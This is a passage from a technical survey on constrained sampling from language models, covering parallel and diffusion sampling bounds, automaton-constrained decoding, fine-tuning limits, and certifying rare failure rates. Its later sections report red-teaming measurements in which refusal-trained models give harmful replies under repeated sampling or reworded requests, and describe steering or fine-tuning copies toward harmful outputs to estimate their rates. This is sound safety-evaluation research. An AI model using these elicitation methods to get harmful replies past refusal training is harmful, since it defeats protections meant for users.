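The proof divides the positions into about n^(1/3) secret groups. The bits in each group must satisfy parity rules, such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 contain an even number of ones", and some groups have more rules than others. If a call fills in too many bits, it almost certainly breaks a rule in the group with the most rules, and the answer is useless. If it fills in few enough to avoid this, every bit in the groups with fewer rules still looks like a coin toss. The procedure therefore has to discover the groups one at a time. Someone who could read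 the rules from the model's weights would only have to solve a system of linear equations.

Anari and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs about n^(2/3) rounds for any distribution. It puts the positions in random order and guesses all the remaining tokens at once, each from its own distribution given the tokens fixed so far. It then checks in parallel whether one-at-a-time sampling with the same random numbers would have produced the same tokens. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and guesses the rest again. This works because, as the algorithm fixes more tokens, the remaining ones depend less on one another on average.

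Anari, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation*, lowered the number of rounds to about √n. Their algorithm accepts or rejects a whole stretch of guesses at once and splits rejected stretches in half.

| Access and result | Rounds, up to logarithmic factors | Same formula for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes only, lower bound | n | 1,000,000 |
| Any order, 2024 algorithm | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
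| Any order, 2025 algorithm | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Any order, lower bound | n^(1/3) | 100 |

The 2025 bound contains a factor of (log n)³, which is about 8,000 for a million positions with base-2 logarithms. So if the hidden constants are all 1, the 2024 algorithm has the better guarantee at every practical length. Both results also need accurate answers for any set of known tokens, which most language models don't provide.

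### Fluent text and correct text

The standard sampler for masked diffusion models fills several blanks at each step, drawing each token independently of the others in that step. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of steps it needs depends heavily on how success is measured.

For example, suppose a text consists of 500 pairs of bits, where each pair must be 00 or 11, and the sampler fills each position at a random one of 50 steps. Both bits of a pair fall in the same step with probability 1/50, and then they disagree half the time, so about 1% of the pairs are wrong. This raises the perplexity by only about half a percent, however long the text is. But the chance that all 500 pairs are right is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Raising this chance to 90% takes about 2,400 steps, more than the 1,000 that left-to-right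 writing needs. Many of the 2,400 steps fill no position, but even if the sampler skips them, it needs about 820 model calls.

For perplexity, Feng and colleagues prove that the number of steps need not grow with the text's length if each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it. But consider a language in which each token depends on the two before it, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a perplexity at most 54% above the optimum. If the hidden constants are 1, their formula gives two million steps and applies only to texts of more than 20 million tokens.

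The result for whole texts concerns the sequence error rate, the chance that the output is impossible in the target language. If the constraint is that the text be possible in that language, this is the chance of violating it. Feng and colleagues construct a hidden Markov model with 16 tokens for which this rate stays above one half unless the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. This holds for every schedule of how many blanks to fill at each step.

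The theorem shows linear growth in the number of steps only for the standard sampler, which fills positions at random and doesn't check its guesses. In the example with pairs, a sampler that filled one bit of every pair and then the other would need only two steps. With exact conditionals, the any-order algorithms of 2024 and 2025 sample correctly from every distribution, including Feng and colleagues' hidden Markov model, in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than the sequence length.

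The experiments by Feng and colleagues show the same contrast between the two measures. On texts of 1,024 tokens, a masked diffusion model needed 32 steps to match the perplexity of GPT2-medium, a left-to-right model of similar size. This made it 2.28 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the reduction in steps, because each diffusion step processes the whole text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another diffusion model's accuracy dropped sharply once the number of steps fell below the length of the answer. On artificial languages, some outputs were still invalid after 2,048 steps, while left-to-right models made no such errors.

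### Other kinds of noise

Masking is one way to build a diffusion language model. Uniform diffusion instead replaces tokens with random ones, and Gaussian diffusion adds noise to a numerical representation of the text. In both cases, the model learns to reverse the change. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, compare how many model calls the three types need when each call gives an approximately correct prediction for every position.

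The target is a random list of exponentially many d-bit strings, each equally likely. The procedure is given neither the strings nor their number. Uniform and Gaussian diffusion need √d calls, up to logarithmic factors. For masked diffusion, some approximate models require about d calls from any procedure.

For example, suppose the list contains 2^200 strings of 1,000 bits. If a procedure fills in 190 bits at random, about 1,000 strings on the list match them, so each remaining bit looks almost like a coin toss. If it fills in 210 bits at random, probably no string matches. An approximate model may return any output for such a call, because real texts almost never lead to it. Only calls with roughly 200 filled bits are informative, and the procedure isn't given this number. For masked diffusion, the useful range is a fraction of about (log d)/d of all noise levels, or 0.7% for d = 1,000.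 For the other two types, it is about the square root of that fraction, or 8%, so finding it takes fewer calls.

These figures count calls, not rounds, and a procedure could try many noise levels in the same round. The bound for masked diffusion also assumes worst-case errors, and a trained model's errors may be less harmful.

Chen and Wang also prove a more favourable result, that the number of calls in uniform and Gaussian diffusion needs to grow only with the dual total correlation. Earlier work had established this for masked diffusion. The dual total correlation is the entropy of the text minus the entropy each token retains when all the others are known, summed over tokens. It is zero for independent coin tosses and 1 bit for a single coin toss repeated 1,000 times. For the 500 matching pairs it is 500 bits, so the result does not guarantee a large saving there.

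*Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) proves lower bounds on the number of rounds, but only for continuous data with d coordinates. It assumes that the model's scores are accurate on average over noisy samples and allows a polynomial number of calls per round. Some smooth distributions with nearly equal spread in every direction then need about d^(1/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Uniform distributions over certain boxes need a number of rounds proportional to d, though the side lengths of these boxes differ by exponentially large factors.

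To prove the lower bounds, Kou and Wang divide the coordinates into blocks and construct a model whose answer about one block is useful only if the call already contains plausible values for the earlier blocks. With high probability, each round therefore uncovers at most one more block. A version of the 2025 algorithm for continuous data takes about √d rounds. This version doesn't contradict the bound for boxes, because it requires exact answers or errors that are small everywhere.

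### Enforcing an automaton in parallel

All these bounds concern unconditional sampling. Adding a condition can make a diffusion model much harder to sample from, as the result on diffusion posterior sampling showed. But if a finite automaton can check the condition, guaranteeing a valid text takes little extra time.

Ordinary masking doesn't work when a model fills several positions at once. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is allowed in either position, but a sampler that chooses the two characters independently can still write "..", which is invalid.

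Their method draws all the blanks together. At each step, it takes the model's separate predictions for the positions and samples from their product restricted to texts that the automaton accepts. Since the predictions are independent, only the automaton links the positions. The backward recursion for hidden Markov models could therefore do the sampling, with a single hidden state, but it has to go through the positions one after another. Dang and Ermon reorganise the computation as a tree:

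1. For each position, a table gives the probability of moving from any automaton state to any other.
2. Multiplying the tables of neighbouring stretches gives tables for stretches of two positions, then four, then eight, up to the whole text.
3. The method draws the automaton's state in the middle of the text, then the states at the quarter points, and so on, treating all stretches of the same size in parallel. Finally, it draws the tokens.

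For 256 positions, the tree has 8 levels in each direction instead of 256 sequential steps. It needs more arithmetic, by a factor of up to the number of automaton states, but a graphics processor can do it in parallel. On 200 function-calling problems with Dream-7B, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, the tree raised the time per problem from 24.3 to 25.4 seconds, or 4%. The sequential version took 51.9 seconds.

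The output is always valid, even if the model fills every blank in a single step. This is consistent with the n^(1/3) bound for finding any possible text, because that bound concerns rules hidden in the model, and here the user supplies the rules as an automaton.

Matching the model's conditional distribution is a separate problem, and Dang and Ermon say that sampling from it exactly remains intractable. Suppose a model writes 00 and 11 with probability 49.5% each, and 01 and 10 with probability 0.5% each, and the constraint rules out 11. In the conditional distribution, 00 has probability 98%. But when both positions are blank, the model predicts each bit separately and gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so filling both at once under the constraint produces 00, 01 and 10 with probability one third each. Filling one position at a time raises the probability of 00 only to 66%, because the first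 step ignores how strongly the second bit depends on the first.

These are the results for Dream-7B when it chose the most likely tokens. With the constraint, every output was valid.

| Task | Valid without the constraint | Correct without the constraint | Correct with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in Python format | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
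| Database queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| School mathematics | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The Sudoku automaton enforced only the format and the given numbers, so the model still had to satisfy the row, column and box rules on its own. On database queries, the constraint raised the share of valid outputs by 28 percentage points but the share of correct ones by only 0.3 points.

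## Steering and fine-tuning the model

Masks, verifiers and rejection control a model's output from outside. A user can also change the model or its input so that it generates valid texts more often without these controls.

Prompting adds an instruction or examples to the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on texts that satisfy the constraint, which changes its weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state as it generates text. A simple way to find the vector is to run the model on texts with the desired property and texts without it, record the internal state at one layer, and subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the effect.

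Steering and fine-tuning can greatly raise the acceptance probability p, but neither guarantees the constraint on its own. Both change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The softmax turns a score s into a probability proportional to e^s, which is above zero for every finite score. A token that scores 20 points below the most likely one can still have a probability of about two in a billion. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning therefore never reduces the probability of any text to zero. A model fine-tuned on texts without the word "bad" will write that word less often, but it can still do so.

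Sampling software that cuts off unlikely tokens gives them a probability of exactly zero. Guaranteeing the constraint would then require proving that invalid tokens fall below the cutoff for every prompt and prefix, and a higher p doesn't establish that.

### How often altered models still fail

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) steers a model with a classifier for qualities such as toxicity or sentiment. For each likely next token, the method drafts a continuation and scores it. It then uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how the score would change for slightly different texts, to estimate the continuation probability V. The outputs satisfied constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic more than 95% of the time. That is a high rate for qualities that no automaton describes, but up to 5% of outputs may still violate the constraint.

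Lower failure rates are hard to detect in ordinary tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models fine-tuned to refuse them. They compared the greedy reply, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to the same request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
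|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably overstates the problem somewhat, because another model judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that this judge is usually more accurate than that. Still, the table shows that one reply per request reveals little about rare failures.

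Instructed models also violate constraints that a program can check exactly. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B for 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". Even after prompting and fine-tuning aimed at this word, the model included it in only 41.6% of its texts.

### Could another model satisfy the constraint exactly?

Better training may not fix these failures. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, there is an autoregressive model and a constraint such that no autoregressive model with efficiently computable next-token probabilities has exactly the first model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. Here "efficiently" means in time polynomial in the length of the prefix. Both the original model and the constraint in the proof are efficient in this sense.

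The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula, a separator and an assignment of true or false to the variables. For the formula

(v₁ or not v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₃)

the assignment 110 is valid and 010 is not. The argument goes as follows:

1. The original model gives every pair of a formula and an assignment some probability, whether or not the assignment satisfies the formula. Tossing coins for each symbol is enough.
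2. The constraint accepts a text if it has the right format and the assignment satisfies the formula, which is quick to check.
3. Suppose that an efficient autoregressive model had exactly the conditional distribution. It would begin a text with a given formula with nonzero probability if and only if the formula had a solution.
4. Anyone could compute this probability by multiplying the next-token probabilities along the formula. This would decide quickly whether any formula has a solution, so P would equal NP.

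The argument depends only on which texts have nonzero probability, so it rules out any model that can write all the valid texts and nothing else, even if their relative frequencies are wrong. It doesn't rule out a model that always writes the same solved formula.

Read literally, the formal version needs no assumption about P and NP. It defines an autoregressive model as one that applies a softmax to a list of real numbers. Such a model gives every text a nonzero probability, so it can't match a conditional distribution that excludes any text. The assumption matters, and the proof is informative, for models that can also output probabilities of exactly zero, such as a model with a mask.

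An earlier paper by Lin, Jaech and colleagues, *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, inspired the theorem. The paper allows a model to have different parameters for each text length n. Finding them may take any amount of data and computation, but their number can grow only polynomially with n. Even so, for some sets of texts that a program can recognise quickly, no standard autoregressive model can write exactly the texts in the set, so more training doesn't help. This result assumes that polynomially many precomputed parameters don't make NP-hard problems easy, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

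Lin and colleagues list alternatives, each with a drawback. An energy-based model assigns each finished text a score that is quick to compute, but sampling from it may be slow. The conditional distribution can already be expressed this way, by scoring each valid text with the model's probability and each invalid text with 0. A model with hidden variables can sample quickly, but computing the probability of a given text may be slow. For the formulas, such a model can choose the assignment in its hidden variables and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. A lookup table can store any distribution over texts of limited length, but its size may grow exponentially with that length.

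The proof doesn't rule out an efficient model that comes close to the conditional distribution, but for some constraints a cryptographic argument does. Suppose the model writes two random strings, y and then x, and the text is valid if y = f(x) for a one-way function f. The conditional distribution then consists of the pairs (f(x), x) studied by Arnon and colleagues. By their theorem, no efficient left-to-right sampler can have a small KL divergence from this distribution, not even one that can't compute its own probabilities.

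### GUARD: fine-tune, then reject

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, combines fine-tuning with rejection sampling. It trains a second model to approximate the conditional distribution, draws whole texts from that model, and returns the first valid one. An outcome verifier checks each text, so every output is valid, and training affects only the number of draws and the distribution of the outputs.

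Let r(x) be the altered model's probability of a text, and let p′ be its acceptance probability. After rejection, a valid text x has probability r(x)/p′. Hence, for every valid text,

ln[p(x | A) / r(x)] = ln[p(x | A) / (r(x)/p′)] + ln(1/p′)

Averaging over the conditional distribution turns the first two logarithms into KL divergences:

KL(target ‖ altered model) = KL(target ‖ GUARD's output) + ln(1/p′)

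Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both the distortion of the output and the number of draws. The equation holds for any altered model that can generate every valid text, including a prompted or steered one. For the unaltered model, the distortion is zero and the divergence equals ln(1/p).

The equation also shows why a high acceptance rate isn't enough. A model that almost always writes one particular valid text has p′ close to 1, so nearly all of its divergence is distortion. In the experiments, prompting had a milder form of this problem. Asking the model to include "amazing" made valid texts much more common, but the word tended to appear near the beginning and the texts resembled one another. Their average similarity was 0.488, compared with 0.365 for the conditional distribution and 0.372 for the trained version of GUARD.

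Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on valid texts drawn from the original model. For the "amazing" constraint, a draw is valid with probability p = 0.0023, so 800,000 draws yield about 1,840 training texts. GUARD mainly uses distributional policy gradient, which draws texts from the model being trained and weights each valid one in proportion to p(x)/r(x). As the model improves, more draws are valid and training speeds up. The best version avoided the slow start by beginning with prompted samples.

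| Task | Base model | Valid before training | Valid after training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include "amazing" in 30 tokens | Gemma-2B | 0.23% | 41.6% | about 180 times |
| Give a sad story a happy ending | GPT-2 | 0.5% | 30.6% | about 60 times |

On the first task, GUARD needs an average of 2.4 draws per valid text, compared with 435 for the original model. A cap of 26 draws keeps the failure probability δ at or below one in a million, while the original model needs a cap of about 6,000. Including the 800,000 training draws but not the training updates, GUARD uses fewer total draws than the original model after about 1,850 valid texts. The 1/p bound covers procedures that draw from the original model, so these results are consistent with it.

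GUARD's output distribution is less satisfactory. For "amazing", its KL divergence from the conditional distribution was 0.633, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.56. The true distance may be much smaller. Kim and colleagues also tested a sampler that writes 29 tokens normally and forces "amazing" as the last one if it hasn't appeared. This sampler always includes the word, but more than 99% of its texts end with it, and its divergence is 6.06, almost the same as the original model's 6.07.

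For the one-way-function constraint, the equation rules out a good version of GUARD because any efficient proposal must have a large divergence. GUARD would therefore need a great many draws or badly distort the distribution.

### Certifying a failure rate by testing

GUARD still checks every output. If an exact verifier runs quickly, there is little reason not to use it this way. But when the check takes an expert several hours, or the text is a command that takes effect immediately, the guarantee has to come from testing the model before use.

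Suppose a tester draws n texts and certifies the model only if none of them fails. Let δ now be the chance that the tester is willing to take of certifying a model with a failure rate of ε or more. Such a model passes with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the formula for the cap on rejection sampling applies with ε in place of p:

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = one in a million and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(20) is about 3.0, so the test needs 3 million draws without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million draws.

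To pass the test reliably, a model needs a true failure rate far below ε. A model that fails once in two million draws on average passes the test of 3 million draws only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million.

No other test that sees only the model's outputs can do much better. Take a perfect model, and a faulty one that writes an invalid text with probability ε and otherwise behaves exactly like the perfect one. If n draws from the faulty model contain no failure, they have the same distribution as n draws from the perfect model. The test must then treat the two alike, however cleverly it analyses the texts. Therefore

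P(faulty model passes) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ · P(perfect model passes)

If the perfect model always passes the test, keeping the left side at or below δ requires at least ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) draws, which is almost exactly ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. In the example, even a test that passes the perfect model only half the time needs 2.3 million draws.

Letting the tester choose the prompts doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose there are ten billion equally likely prompts and the model fails on a secret set of 10,000 of them. Each prompt the tester tries has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the set, so the test again needs about 3 million prompts.

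Next-token access changes the number of queries a test needs by only a constant factor. For example, a model that begins with 20 coin tosses and fails after one of the 2^20 possible openings has a failure rate of about one in a million. Finding the bad opening is an unstructured search, so a test that always passes a perfect model must try about 95% of the openings, which takes about a million queries.

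### When the prompts change

The certificate covers the average failure rate over the prompts in the test. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in ten million test prompts. The model will probably still pass the test of 3 million draws. But if that kind makes up 1% of prompts in actual use, at least 1% of the replies will fail. In general, the failure rate can rise by a factor of up to the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in the test.

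Small changes in wording can greatly increase the chance that a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The low estimate is uncertain, but shifts of several orders of magnitude also occurred for other requests and models.

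Testers can predict some of this variation. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of the reworded requests and used the results to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but both groups came from a random split of one collection. Users who start asking about different things, or attackers who search for a bad prompt, would break the assumption that new requests resemble the tested ones.

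### Estimating rare failures from the weights

A tester who has the weights can use them as well as the model's outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem of estimating a failure rate ε that is too low to measure by sampling. With far fewer than 1/ε samples, the tester almost always sees no failures, whether ε is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

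Their experiments used transformers with one, two or four layers that always output the most likely next token, so only the prompts were random. They measured the true probabilities of chosen output tokens with 2^32 random prompts and kept tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was then allowed 2^16 (about 65,000) model calls.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws from a distribution q that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each draw x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The estimate is the average weight over all draws, counting zero for draws without the event. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find prompts that favoured the chosen token.

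The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a failure. In the version that worked better, Wu and Hilton split the internal state for each prompt into two parts. They then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 2^16 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was best overall.

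Wu and Hilton still see a role for extrapolation, because importance sampling needs examples of inputs that produce the output in question. If a model outputs the SHA-256 fingerprint of its input, for example, finding an input with a particular fingerprint is infeasible, but treating the fingerprint as random gives 2^−256 as a sensible estimate of its probability. This estimate rests on a reasonable but unproven assumption about the function.

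Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise using true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, since a real tester wouldn't know these probabilities. They note that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens and that extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their alternative splits a rare event into stages. For example, an event with probability 10^−9 can be the last of nine stages, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before. The method works on the model's internal states and assumes a simplified distribution for them, which can bias the result. On the one-layer and four-layer models, it did better than extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more.

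In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling for a simpler kind of network. They use the weights to calculate approximate means, correlations and higher-order statistics of the internal values, layer by layer. They prove that this takes less computation than sampling, by a factor of the network's width, when the weights are random, the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. In one experiment, the method used as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, and its relative error was below 30% even for probabilities near two in a million. However, the guarantees cover only random networks, and training makes the weights far from random.

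Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the random replies of ordinary language models. They steer the model towards harmful replies, let the steered model write the first few tokens, and may then switch back to the original model. This keeps the ratios p(x)/q(x) moderate. At failure rates around 10^−4, their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

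Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more likely. A penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few ways of producing the event. They tested GPT-2 and a Gemma-2 model on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^−9. For events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7 in which certain tokens appeared, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. In their comparison, a random walk based on *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events rarer than about 10^−5.

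These methods evade the black-box bound when they estimate a probability, because they use information that the bound excludes, but they don't yet replace the 3 million failure-free draws as a certificate. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities 10^−9 and 10^−6, and the altered copy raises the first to 50% but leaves the second unchanged. With 1,000 draws from the copy, the tester misses the second kind of failure 99.9% of the time and gets an estimate near 10^−9, which is a thousand times too low, even though the ratios p(x)/q(x) look stable. Importance sampling is correct on average only because the other 0.1% of runs give an estimate a thousand times too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed ratios can't certify that the copy covers failures it hasn't produced.

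Even with access to the weights, no efficient estimator can always distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one in Pachet and Roy's SAT model, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. This result concerns how the computation grows as the probability shrinks, so it doesn't establish a minimum amount of computation for certifying a rate of one in a million.
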